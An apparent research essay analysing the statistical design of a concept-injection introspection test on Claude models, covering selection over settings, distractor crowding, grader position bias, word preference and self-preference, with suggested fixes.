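Searching for the best setting, by contrast, makes a high score more likely by luck, so the conclusion depends on how high the scores are. With 50 settings, a best score of 20% would not be evidence that a model beat chance, while 28% would be fairly strong evidence. A score of 30% is hard to attribute to luck even after allowing for the search in all nine released models, since the probability that any of 450 settings would reach it is at most about 3%. Lindsey describes the results as "well above chance levels", which would be a strange way to describe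 20% but fits 30%. If that description matches the plots, the results survive the correction for selection.

Selection alone is a poor explanation of the Opus 4.1 result for two further reasons. The model's successes lie within a connected range of layers and strengths, while lucky scores at unrelated settings would be scattered. The best layer was also the same as in the detection experiment. If Lindsey had reused that layer from the start, only five strengths would have been left to search, and 11 hits would have been enough.

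The unreported word order is a more serious gap. If the target was always last and the grader chose the last word 18% of the time, the best of 50 independent, useless settings would reach 30% in about three out of four searches. It would reach 40% in only about 1% of searches, so a score that high would still be hard to explain this way. Publishing the code that builds the list would show where the target was placed.

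The ranking of the models is less secure than the claim that they beat chance. With 50 trials per model and hit rates around 40%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about ten percentage points, so a gap of less than about 20 points is weak evidence that one model is better. Giving both models the same sentence-word pairs would remove some of this noise. The search over settings also raises some models' scores more than others', because a model that does equally well at many settings has more chances of a lucky score than one that works at a single layer.

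## How the nine distractors change the score

If the target is "volcanoes" and the answer is "mountain", the grading model will probably choose the target over "denim", "milk" and "secrecy", but may well choose "boulders" or "avalanches" if they are among the distractors. Lindsey's program draws the distractors at random, so some trials are much harder than others.

### One answer for several targets

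Suppose the tested model answers "water". Four of the 50 concept words are obviously related to it: oceans, fountains, aquariums and snow. Suppose the grader ranks them in that order. If the target is oceans, the answer always scores a hit. If the target is fountains, it scores a hit only if oceans is not among the nine distractors, which is true of 82% of lists. The hit rate is 66% for aquariums and 54% for snow.

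A model that answered "water" to all four vectors would therefore score about 75% on these concepts, although nobody could tell from its answers which of the four the experimenter had injected.

In the detection experiment, "water" was among the words that Lindsey's models reported detecting after injections of random or reversed vectors, and a helpful-only version of Opus 4 named it when nothing had been injected. In the ten-word experiment, the displayed sentence could also prompt this answer, because at least seven of the fifty sentences involve water, from waves on a shoreline to a leaky faucet.

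Lindsey wanted to know whether answers were "noticeably related" to the injected concept, so a vague answer like "water" for oceans counts as a hit. Such hits may be enough to test whether a model confuses an injected concept with its text, but they don't show that the model can name the concept.

### Crowded lists

Random lists can also cause a good answer to be marked wrong. If the target is "frosts" and the model answers "ice", the grader will pick "Frosts" from most lists, but it may pick "Snow" if that is also an option. This is semantic crowding, where a distractor is so close in meaning to the target that an approximate answer fits both. It doesn't affect exact answers, because "Frosts" is still the best match for "frosts".

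Lindsey's 50 words include several groups of related words. Snow, frosts and avalanches form one group, and boulders, quarries, caverns and monoliths form another. Milk, bread, sugar and vegetables are all food. Rubber and plastic are also related, but denim isn't closely related to any other word on the list.

The probability of crowding depends on how many neighbours the target has in the pool. Apart from the target, the pool has 49 words, of which 9 go on the list and 40 stay off it. The first neighbour stays off with probability 40/49. If it does, 39 of the 48 remaining places are off the list, so the second neighbour stays off with probability 39/48, and so on. For a target with *k* neighbours, the probability that at least one is on the list is

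P(crowding) = 1 − (40/49) × (39/48) × … × ((41 − *k*)/(50 − *k*))

This gives an 18% chance that a neighbour appears among the distractors if the word has one neighbour, 34% if it has two and 46% if it has three. "Rubber" would appear with "Plastic" on about one list in five, and "boulders" with another stone word on nearly half of its lists.

Crowding distorts comparisons between concepts. If the model answered "rock" for each of the four stone words, it would score about 75% on them, by the same calculation as for "water". If it answered "cloth" for denim, it would score close to 100%. The two answers are about equally vague, but judging by hit rates, the model would seem to recognise denim better than boulders.

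### What a category is worth

The calculation for "water" has a general form. Suppose the answers reveal the target's category and nothing else, and the grader picks any listed word from that category. With targets and distractors from one pool, each listed word is equally likely to be the target. If a category has three words on the list, the target is one of them with probability 3/10, and the grader then finds it one time in three. The category contributes 3/10 × 1/3 = 1/10 to the hit rate. A category with a single word on the list also contributes 1/10. So

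hit rate = average number of categories on a list ÷ 10

If the 50 words fell into ten categories of five, a random ten-word list would contain 6.9 categories on average. A model that could never tell two members of a category apart would score 69%.

Even a category unrelated to meaning, such as whether a word is plural, can raise the score. Nearly every list contains both plurals and other nouns, so an answer that revealed only whether the target was plural would score 20%, twice the chance level. This could happen in practice, because the prompts used to make the concept vectors contained the words in these forms. The baseline words also include both, so subtracting their average doesn't remove the difference between "volcanoes" and "bread". An injected vector may therefore make a plural answer more likely, and the grader may then be more likely to choose a plural option.

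Abstractness can have the same effect. Seven of the words are clearly abstract: illusions, sadness, secrecy, information, peace, memories and harmonies. When one of them is the target, 27% of lists contain none of the other six. An answer like "thoughts" could then score a hit for "secrecy" just because the other nine words name things like trumpets and bags.

Word frequency matters because models give some wrong answers more often than others. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models misnamed an injected concept, they tended to give common, concrete and pleasant words. Even excluding the "apple" answers, Qwen's wrong guesses averaged 4.06 on a five-point concreteness scale, against 3.70 for the injected concepts. Llama showed the same tendency. In the ten-word test, such answers would presumably lead the grader to choose "Bread" or "Trees" more often than "Dynasties", so everyday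 targets would get more undeserved hits.

An experimenter can reduce these effects by drawing all ten words from a matched group, such as plural concrete nouns of similar frequency. Lindsey's pool is too small to form many such groups. A better source would be the 821 concepts that Lederman and Mahowald chose to cover a range of frequencies and noun types. Published concreteness ratings exist for many English words.

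### Distractors that appear in the sentence

A sentence that contains a concept word, like the one about bread baking in the oven, can lead to a false hit even when that word isn't the target. Suppose the target is "milk" and the model answers "bread" because it has just read the word. If "Bread" is on the list, as it is for 18% of lists, the grader chooses it and the trial is correctly scored as a miss. Otherwise, the grader must choose another word related to bread, and "Milk" may be the best option.

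A distractor from the sentence can also turn a deserved hit into a miss. If the target is "sugar" and the model answers "cake", the sentence and the injection may both have influenced the answer. The grader would probably choose "Sugar" from most lists, but it could choose "Bread" if that word came from the sentence and was on the list.

Other sentences only suggest a concept. For example, a sentence about an orchestra tuning its instruments suggests both "trumpets" and "harmonies". To catch these too, the experimenter could ask the model about each sentence several times without an injection, then exclude any concept related to its usual answers as a target or distractor for that sentence.

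Alternatively, the experimenter could add a word from the sentence to every list on purpose, so that the grader can choose it when an answer is based on the sentence. Because the added word is never the target, the chance level would no longer be 10%, and the experimenter would have to measure it with control runs.

### Longer and shorter lists

Ten options are a compromise. The table shows how other list lengths would compare, using the same pool of 50 words. The third column gives the number of hits needed to beat chance at the 5% level in 50 trials at one setting chosen beforehand. The last column assumes ten categories of five words each.

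| Words on the list | Chance level | Hits needed in 50 trials | Crowding with three neighbours | Score if answers reveal only the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 19 | 18% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 46% | 69% |
| 20 | 5% | 6 | 78% | 47% |
| 50 | 2% | 4 | 100% | 20% |

A longer list makes the grader less likely to pick the right word by chance and gives less credit for vague answers. Showing the grader the whole pool also removes the variation that comes from drawing distractors at random, since every trial then has the same ones. But a longer list also makes the grader's task harder, because it has to compare more words and make finer distinctions.

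Adding distractors helps only if the grader might choose them. Exam designers call a wrong option that almost nobody picks a non-functioning distractor. Studies of human multiple-choice tests have often found that few questions have more than two functioning distractors, and that three options in total do about as well as four or five. Exam writers choose wrong options to tempt a student who half knows the answer, but words drawn at random aren't chosen to tempt the grader. For the answer "dough", a list might have "Bread" as the target and nine words that no grader would consider. Counting how often the grader picks each distractor when it is available would show which ones are functioning.

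### Lessons from intruder and detection tests

Researchers who study topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a set of documents into topics, have long had to choose wrong options. In 2009, Chang and colleagues introduced the word-intrusion task to test whether people could make sense of these topics. According to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), people saw six terms, five of them the most frequent in one topic, and picked the odd one out. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) states that the intruder had to be improbable in that topic but probable in another. The second condition is a rough form of frequency matching, since a rare word could stand out whatever the other words were. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content* (2012) cites the finding that models that did better on the usual statistical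 measure, prediction of unseen text, tended to have topics that people found harder to interpret.

Intruders from another topic can still be very easy to find. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), annotators saw six conversation summaries and tried to pick out the one from a different topic. They succeeded 93.3%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time in three datasets, while guessing would give 17%. This is good evidence that the topics were coherent, but not that people could tell a topic from its nearest neighbour. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) introduces a separate task for this, Topic Word Mixing, in which people judge how distinct topics are.

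Tests of sparse autoencoders are a close parallel in interpretability. These networks split a model's activations into many components called features, and a language model writes a short explanation of each feature, such as "words for American football positions". Other tests then check the explanation. In the detection test from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), a scorer model reads the explanation and five pieces of text, then predicts which of the texts activate the feature.

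If the other texts are random, a vague explanation can pass. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an example from an earlier scoring method. One feature responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" scored highly. Random text seldom contains the word, so it rarely exposes the mistake.

In 2024, EleutherAI tested harder wrong options by taking the non-activating texts from the ten most similar features instead of from random text. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about the level of guessing, then rose again as the features became less similar. The fall overstates the problem because similar features are often active on the same text. The researchers didn't filter out these cases, so some of the texts counted as wrong were right. A list of near-synonyms in the ten-word test could have the same defect,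 since "secrecy" and "hiding" may both be reasonable choices when the answer is "concealment".

Later work supports the use of similar wrong options. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used sentences close to the activating ones and found that these refuted bad explanations more effectively. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still scores each explanation with ten random sentences that don't activate the feature. High scores on the usual tests don't guarantee much, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with fully trained autoencoders on four evaluation metrics.

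*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counted how often one label fits several features. Of 722 features that human experts had labelled, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101. Identifying one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supplied 6.65, or 70%. By the same measure, identifying one of 50 injected words takes 5.6 bits, and naming its category, if there are ten of equal size, supplies 3.3, or 59%. An answer like "water" has the same problem as the label "plural nouns", because it is accurate but fits too many things.

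McCann proposes scoring each explanation on texts that activate either the feature or a similar one, but not both. An explanation that fits both features equally well would score about 50%, even if it scored well against random text. The proposal is untested with a model as judge.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a test in which the task was to find the intruder among five texts. Four texts activated the same feature and the intruder did not, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. People averaged 65% over 56 features. In a harder version, all five texts activated the feature, but the intruder did so at a different strength. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored close to chance when the strengths were similar. It scored 51% in the easiest case, where the intruder activated the feature weakly and the other four did so strongly. When the intruder's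 activation was strong and the others' were weak, it scored about 13%, which is below chance. The difficulty of telling two things apart can therefore depend on which one is the target. In the ten-word test, scores for "snow" with "frosts" as a distractor don't show what the scores would be for "frosts" with "snow" as a distractor.

An intruder test can also measure something simpler than its designers intended. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied one to a model that predicts protein structures. Over 5,640 trials with five options each, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the intruder 34.3% of the time. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found it 36.3% of the time, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the judge also passed with the rule. The prompt told the judge to start from the amino acids,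 which partly explains the similarity. The paper recommends using intruders with the same amino acids to test for more than amino acid identity. An experimenter could run a similar check on the ten-word test by choosing a random listed word with the same grammatical number as the answer. If this rule finds the right word more often than the 10% expected by chance, the lists need better matching.

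### Scoring the same answers on harder lists

To find out how precise the answers are, the experimenter can regrade the same answers with different distractors. The grader scores each stored answer three times, with random distractors, with distractors from the same broad category, and with near-synonyms. The tested model doesn't have to run again, and its answers can't cause differences between the three scores because they stay the same.

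Lindsey's detection experiment already used suitable categories, with 50 words each for abstract nouns, concrete nouns, verbs, countries and famous people. For the target "justice", the distractors could include "loyalty", "wisdom" and "defeat". Near-synonym lists would need new words, such as "sleet", "hail", "slush" and "frost" for "snow". The experimenter would have to make a vector for each new word and use each equally often as the target, because the chance level is 10% only if targets and distractors come from the same pool.

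The next table uses an invented pool of 500 concepts in five categories of 100, with each category split into ten groups of ten near-synonyms. In this example, the grader always picks a word that fits what the answer reveals, and guesses if the answer reveals nothing.

| What the answers reveal | Random list | Same-category list | Near-synonym list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
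| The category ("something in nature") | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| The group of near-synonyms ("something icy") | 92% | 67% | 10% |
| The exact word in 40% of trials, nothing in the rest | 46% | 46% | 46% |

On random lists, a model that conveys only the word's category scores almost the same as a model that names the exact word in 40% of trials. Their scores differ clearly on same-category lists. A model that conveys only the word's group of near-synonyms scores nearly perfectly on random lists and falls to chance only on the hardest lists.

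A low score on near-synonyms could also result from the grader's errors. To check this, the experimenter can give the grader the exact target words and some clear descriptions of them. Jedryszek and Crook found such a check essential. On 20 features with known answers, their judge scored 17%, below chance, when it could write only 16 tokens, and 97% when it could write 512. The ten-word prompt requires a one-word answer, which may be enough to tell volcanoes from denim but not sleet from hail.

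The concept vectors may also be too similar. If the vectors for sleet and hail point in almost the same direction, injecting one is nearly the same as injecting the other, and the tested model has little basis for telling them apart. The experimenter can measure the angle between each pair of vectors before choosing the lists. EleutherAI selected its similar features by comparing the directions that represented them. An experimenter could choose distractors at several levels of similarity and plot the hit rate against that similarity, which would show how close two concepts can be before the answers stop distinguishing them.

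## Biases of the grader

The grader's biases have little effect when the answer is clear. If the tested model outputs "Volcanoes" and that word is on the list, nearly any language model will pick it, regardless of its position. Biases matter for answers such as "ice", which fits several words on some lists, and for garbled text, which fits none.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how much position bias depends on the difficulty of the choice. They asked seven open models to choose between two investments, then swapped the order and asked again. A model that chooses by content picks the same investment both times, so the position of its choice changes. When one investment was better in every respect, no model picked the same position twice in any of 1,260 comparisons. The models did so 14% of the time when the higher return came with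 a higher risk, and 42% of the time when the two investments were about equally attractive. Random choices would repeat the position 50% of the time, so content made little difference in that last case.

The same grader can therefore be almost unbiased when the tested model usually names the concept, and heavily biased when it usually fails.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by moving the right answer to the same place in every question of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Llama 30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. The score of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

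A model with such scores might be biased against the last position or against the letter D. To tell which, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters so that any letter could label any position, and the bias hardly changed. They then removed the letters, so that gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out the option it chose. The spread in its accuracy across the four options fell from 5.5 percentage points to 1.0, which showed that most of its bias had been a preference for certain letters.

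Lindsey's list has no letters or numbers, and the grader replies with the word itself, so a preference for certain letters can't affect its choice, though a preference for certain positions in the list still can. Llama 30B kept a pronounced bias when the letters were removed. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing exam questions put the right answer first more often when the options had no labels. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the result is a reason not to assume that an unlabelled list is free of position bias.

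Newer models show less position bias on exams. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the moved answers. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used questions from the American law school admission test and found no position bias in any of eight models, including Claude Opus 4, a close relative of Lindsey's grader. Shuffling the options changed 25% to 30% of the small models' answers, but it helped about as often as it hurt.

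The results are less reassuring when models compare pieces of writing, where there may be no right answer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges read 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner each time. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, about the rate expected from random choice. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined cases where a judge's verdict on two summaries changed with their order. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 such cases, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794, and whichever came first both times in only one.

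Other judges show little or no bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro split its verdicts almost evenly between first and second place. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, split them about 62 to 38. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about others in its family, and Opus 4's even-handedness on law school questions doesn't establish how Sonnet 4 behaves on garbled text.

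In the ten-word test, position bias distorts the results most when the target is always in the same position. Suppose a tested model names the concept in 30% of trials and gives garbled answers in the rest, and the grader picks the last word for 40% of the garbled answers. The hit rate is 30% + 70% × 10% = 37% if the lists are shuffled, but 30% + 70% × 40% = 58% if the target is always last.

Letting the grader reason before it answers may help, though the evidence is mixed. Lindsey's prompt doesn't allow this, because it asks for one word. Li and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 points to 1.5 but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6, and that models trained to reason at length showed almost no bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning first, the estimated position bias grew in all four and changed direction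 in one. Li and colleagues used exam questions, which had right answers for the reasoning to find, while Buchanan and Foster used investments, which often didn't. A garbled answer is more like the investments, so reasoning is more likely to help with "ice" than with "the the fl fl the".

### Averaging over several orders

Shuffling each list once is enough to keep the chance level at 10%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studied judges that score text against written criteria, also considers random shuffling sufficient if the only aim is to improve agreement with human ratings. But after a single shuffle, the result for each unclear answer still depends on luck. The experimenter can remove that luck by sending the grader the same answer with the words in several orders and combining the replies.

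Ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that needs far fewer, cyclic permutation, which rotates the list one step at a time. Ten rotations put every word in every position exactly once. The table shows what these rotations would reveal about some idealised graders.

| Answer | Grader's habit | Votes over ten rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Picks the matching word | 10 for "Volcanoes" |
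| Garbled text | Picks the first word | 1 for each word |
| Garbled text | Prefers "Oceans" | 10 for "Oceans" |
| Ice | Picks "Frosts" or "Snow", whichever comes first | 9 for one, 1 for the other, if they are neighbours on the list |

If each trial's score is the target's share of the ten votes, a grader with pure position bias always gives a garbled answer 0.1. With a single order, it would give 0 or 1 by luck. Rotation doesn't correct for a grader's preference for a particular word, as the third row shows.

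The flaw in the last row is less obvious. If "Frosts" comes just before "Snow" in the list, it stays ahead in nine of the ten rotations, so the two words aren't treated equally. Adding ten rotations of the reversed list would fix this, because "Snow" would be ahead in nine of those. Grading 50 answers at one setting would then take 1,000 short grader calls instead of 50.

The rule for breaking ties also matters. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose the last of four options 22 times in 50. Asking each question with the options in three different orders and taking a majority vote changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. If all three votes differed, the system kept its original answer, so any position bias in that answer remained. Using each option's share of the votes or breaking ties at random would be safer for the ten-word test.

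Raw counts of the chosen positions can also mislead, because some of the apparent bias in this example came from the answer key. After the vote, the system still chose the last option 20 times. Only four of its answers were still wrong, so the last option must have been correct in at least 16 of the 50 questions, more than the 12 or 13 expected from an even key.

Averaging makes verdicts less dependent on order, but not necessarily more accurate. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied Laya, a small model that reads a text with a list of options and gives each option a probability. Averaging over ten orders improved its accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the gains was clearly different from zero.

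A grader may change its reply even when it receives exactly the same prompt twice, so an experimenter measuring position bias needs to separate it from this randomness. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, therefore compared reordered questions with exact repeats. Across 18 model versions, reordering changed about eight more answers per hundred than repetition did. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, used the same comparison to show that order affected Grok 4's answers on a small dataset beyond their ordinary variation.

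### Word preference

A grader can also favour a word for reasons unrelated to the answer. Satla and Nagaraj asked models to choose among four labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, after telling them that the labels had no meaning. A version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, whatever its position. Grok 3 chose whichever label came first in all 50 replies. Only changing the order of the labels can distinguish Command's word preference from Grok 3's position bias.

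Across 59 model versions, choices were uneven in 78% of the tests with familiar words and 55% of those with arbitrary labels. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 10, 38 of 43 versions gave 7 most often. Lindsey's list consists entirely of familiar words, so a grader with no other basis for choosing may well pick some of them more often than others.

If the answer is no more related to one of the ten words than to the others, the grader's choice depends on other things, such as how common or vivid each word is. Lindsey's prompt may also affect the choice by calling the answer "a word". Given a strange string of letters, the grader might choose the strangest option, perhaps "Xylophones" or "Contraptions". Given a refusal such as "I don't have thoughts", it might choose "Memories" or "Information".

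An experimenter can test these guesses without running the tested model. The program sends the grader answers that contain no information about any concept, together with ordinary random lists, and counts how often the grader picks each word when it is on the list. The answers should include an empty string, random letters, repeated word fragments, refusals and preambles such as "When I read this line", since a grader may favour different words for each.

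With 2,000 lists drawn from the pool of 50, each word would appear about 400 times. An unbiased grader would choose it in 10% of those cases, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Two or three of the 50 words would fall more than two standard errors from 10% by chance, so a limit of three standard errors is better. The grader probably favours a word if it chooses it more than 14.5% of the time, and probably disfavours it if it chooses it less than 5.5% of the time.

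Full lists of ten are better than pairs for measuring the grader's preferences among words. Khan and colleagues found that adding options changed Laya's preference between two existing ones. Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the right option against a fixed rival by between 1.3 and 8, depending on the model and the questions. Buchanan and Foster found a similar effect in their models when they added a clearly inferior third investment. A grader that slightly prefers "Oceans" to "Denim" in a pair may prefer it much more, or much less, on a list of ten.

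Zou and colleagues dealt with such preferences before their experiment. The model they tested had to pick one of ten labelled tokens, so they first measured its preferences with no vector injected. They ended the prompt with the start of a reply, "It is located in TOKEN", so that the model could not answer "none", and recorded the probability of each of the ten labels. They tried each token in every position, removed tokens with strong biases, and formed groups of ten with similar average probabilities. In the ten-word test the grader makes the choice, so the grader should be screened. Any word that fails the screening should be removed from the pool entirely, because using it only as a target or only as a distractor would shift the chance level.

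If the grader's probabilities are available, the experimenter can correct for its preference for certain words instead of removing them. Suppose the grader gives "Oceans" a probability of 0.40 and "Frosts" 0.30 when the answer is "ice", but 0.32 and 0.05 when the answer is blank and the list is the same. Dividing each word's probability for "ice" by its probability for a blank answer gives 1.25 for "Oceans" and 6 for "Frosts", so "ice" is much stronger evidence for "Frosts" than the raw probabilities suggest. For words the grader rarely chooses, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the blank-answer probability. If the experimenter had estimated 0.02 instead of 0.05 for "Frosts", the ratio would have been 15.

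Zheng and colleagues used a similar correction for answer letters. They estimated a model's preference for certain letters by reordering the options in about 5% of the real questions, then removed that preference from the rest. This meant they didn't have to choose a blank answer as the baseline. Their method is harder to apply to the ten-word test because every trial has a different list and the preference is for particular words rather than letters.

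### What counts as related

Two words can be related because they mean nearly the same thing, belong to one category, name a part and a whole, or often occur together. Lindsey's question, "Which word is it most related to", doesn't specify which relation to use. On some lists it makes a difference:

| Tested model's answer | Same kind of thing | Often found together |
|---|---|---|
| Butter | Milk | Bread |
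| Telescope | Cameras | Constellations |
| Piano | Xylophones | Harmonies |

Psychologists call the first sort of relation taxonomic and the second thematic, and people differ in which they favour.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, compared how people and two versions of Google's Gemma 2 judged the similarity of 46 round things, each either a plant or an artefact. On each trial, a person or model chose which of two things was more similar to a third, either in kind or in size. The researchers then used the judgements to make maps on which similar things lie close together.

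The study also asked the models which option was most similar, without naming a dimension. The resulting maps matched the human maps for kind fairly well (R² = 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match) but hardly matched the human maps for size (R² = 0.02). So the models judged by kind by default. The study doesn't show whether people would have done the same, because its human participants always had a dimension to judge by.

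People and models also differed when both had clear instructions. With a suitable prompt, the models judged size accurately, but their maps still didn't match the human maps well. The researchers suggest that people let an object's kind influence their judgement of its size, while the models judged size separately from kind. Even a grader that follows its instructions perfectly might therefore disagree with human raters. These results are only a rough guide to Lindsey's grader, because Gemma 2 is an older and smaller model than Sonnet 4, and similarity is narrower than relatedness.

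On random lists, the kind of relation the grader favors has a limited effect, because competing words seldom appear together. For example, when the target is "bread", "milk" is among the distractors on 18% of lists. If the answer is "butter", a grader that favors things of the same kind would choose "milk" on those lists and score a hit on the other 82%, while a grader that favors things used together would score a hit every time. If the target were "milk", the two graders would swap scores. Competing words are much more common on lists drawn from a single category, such as food, so the grader's interpretation of "related" matters more there.

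Experimenters can remedy this by stating in the grader's prompt which relation counts. To test whether the model identified the concept, they could ask for the word closest in meaning. They could accept any association if they only want to know whether the injection affected the answer at all. Grading the stored answers under both instructions would show how much of the score depends on looser associations.

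Examples in the prompt could make the instruction clearer, but they can also introduce position bias. When Li and colleagues added five worked examples to the exam prompt, the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2's scores at the best and worst answer positions grew from 1.6 points to 10.1. One possible cause is that the right answers in the examples were unevenly spread across positions, so the experimenter should vary the correct word's position from example to example.

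### Grading a relative's answers

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers of nine Claude models, including its own, so its grades may be affected by self-preference, a tendency of language models to favour text they wrote themselves. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models could recognise their own summaries and rated them more highly.

Part of the effect may come from knowing who wrote the text. Satla and Nagaraj gave models the same answers, labeled sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as another assistant's. The models rated answers labeled as their own 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale. This slight bias didn't carry over to a task with a right answer. When asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions tested corrected every one, whichever label it had.

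Ordinary self-preference has little opportunity to affect the ten-word test. The grader doesn't rate the answer, and it didn't write any of the ten options. The prompt doesn't name the answer's author, and an answer of at most five tokens shows little of the author's style. Even if the grader recognised its own answer, it couldn't deliberately pick the target to favour that answer, because the target is hidden.

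A more serious possibility is that the grader shares the tested model's associations. Suppose an injection of "aquariums" makes the tested model answer "shimmer". A person might connect this with "Silver" or "Mirrors". A grader trained on similar data by the same company might share the tested model's unusual association and choose "Aquariums".

Lindsey discusses work by Song and colleagues, who tested whether language models have special knowledge of themselves. They found that models predict each other's outputs better the more similar they are, and that a model has no advantage in predicting its own outputs beyond what this similarity would explain. This is some indirect evidence that similarity could also help a grader interpret a related model's odd answers, though interpreting an answer is a different task from predicting it.

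Even if the grader is related to the tested model, uninformative answers have an average hit rate of 10%, so a rate well above that would still mean the answers carry information about the injected concept. But some of that information might be in a form that only a related model can read, so a high hit rate alone would not show that the tested model named its thought.

The comparison between models is more vulnerable. Two tested models might each give a clear answer in 30% of trials, an odd but informative one in 40%, and garble in 30%. Guessing on the garbled answers adds 3% to each model's score, since one guess in ten is right. If the grader correctly interprets half of the odd answers from the model related to it but only a quarter of the other model's, the related model scores 30% + 20% + 3% = 53% and the other scores 30% + 10% + 3% = 43%. The ten-point gap comes from the choice of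 grader.

Lindsey's rankings are compatible with such an effect but don't establish it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which belong to the same generation as the grader, Sonnet 4, did best on the ten-word test combined with the copying task. When Lindsey instead asked the models what they were thinking about and Sonnet 4 graded the answers yes or no, the three best were Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 itself. These were also the newest models compared, so greater ability would produce the same ranking. If shared associations were the main cause of the ten-word results, Sonnet 4 might benefit most from its own grading, but Lindsey doesn't list it among the best on that test.

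Regrading the stored answers with a model from another developer would help settle this. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 both to write and to judge the answers, and also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 50 questions. The two judges showed moderate agreement, although their absolute scores differed.

A lower score from the outside grader wouldn't prove that the first grader favoured its relatives, since the outside grader may just be worse at the task. The experimenter needs at least two tested models from different families, A and B, and a grader from each family:

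family effect = (A's score from grader A − A's score from grader B) − (B's score from grader A − B's score from grader B)

If grader A is better at interpreting answers in general, both brackets rise by about the same amount and the difference stays near zero. A clearly positive result would mean that graders do better with answers from models in their own family. Lindsey's study can't provide this comparison because it tested only Claude models.

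### Garbled answers and a "none" option

There is little direct evidence on how a language model chooses among ten words when the answer is meaningless. Khan and colleagues ran the nearest test on Laya, which always spreads its probability over the listed options. They gave it an unrelated text and twelve identical options. An even split would have given each position 8.3%, but one position received up to 2.17 times as much, about 18%. By the threshold they had set, the test was inconclusive.

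Larger models don't always choose one of the options they're given. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the prompt told the models to reply with A or B only. Most put nearly all their probability on those two letters, but Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of it elsewhere. In the ten-word test, a reply other than the given options would count as a miss.

A "none" option would let the grader reject garbled answers openly, but a model may not use it when it should. Zou and colleagues included trials with no injection, where "none" was the right answer. With the labels 0 to 9 in order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in 70% of these trials. With the same digits shuffled, it did so in only 13% and picked a location in the rest. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the labels. A grader could be just as inconsistent about when to choose "none".

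The "none" option also brings back the decision about how close an answer must be to count, which forced choice was meant to avoid. Suppose the tested model gives 50 answers, of which 20 are clear, 10 are vague (such as "warmth" for volcanoes) and 20 are garbled. Without the option, a grader might pick the target for all the clear answers, half of the vague ones and two of the garbled ones, for a hit rate of 54%. With the option, the same answers would score 50% if the grader picked "none" only for the garbled ones, and 40% if it also rejected the vague ones.

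The position of "none" on the list also matters. If it always comes last, a grader that favours the last position will choose it too often. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* addresses a similar problem in comparisons of two summaries where the judge can answer "Equal". It counts a tie as stable only if the judge answers "Equal" in both orders, and separates these ties from cases where the judge does so in only one order. The ten-word test could similarly present the list in several shuffled orders and count "none" as stable only if the grader chooses it in all of them.

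A cleaner solution is to keep the forced choice but also show the grader only the answer, in a separate call, and ask whether it contains a recognisable word or phrase. This second call contains no information about the target beyond the answer itself, so sorting the answers this way leaves the chance level at 10% for both readable and garbled ones.

The experimenter should report the hit rate for all answers as well as for the readable ones. If a strong injection made 45 of 50 answers unreadable and the model named the concept in four of the other five, the hit rate would be 80% among readable answers but only 8% among all answers.

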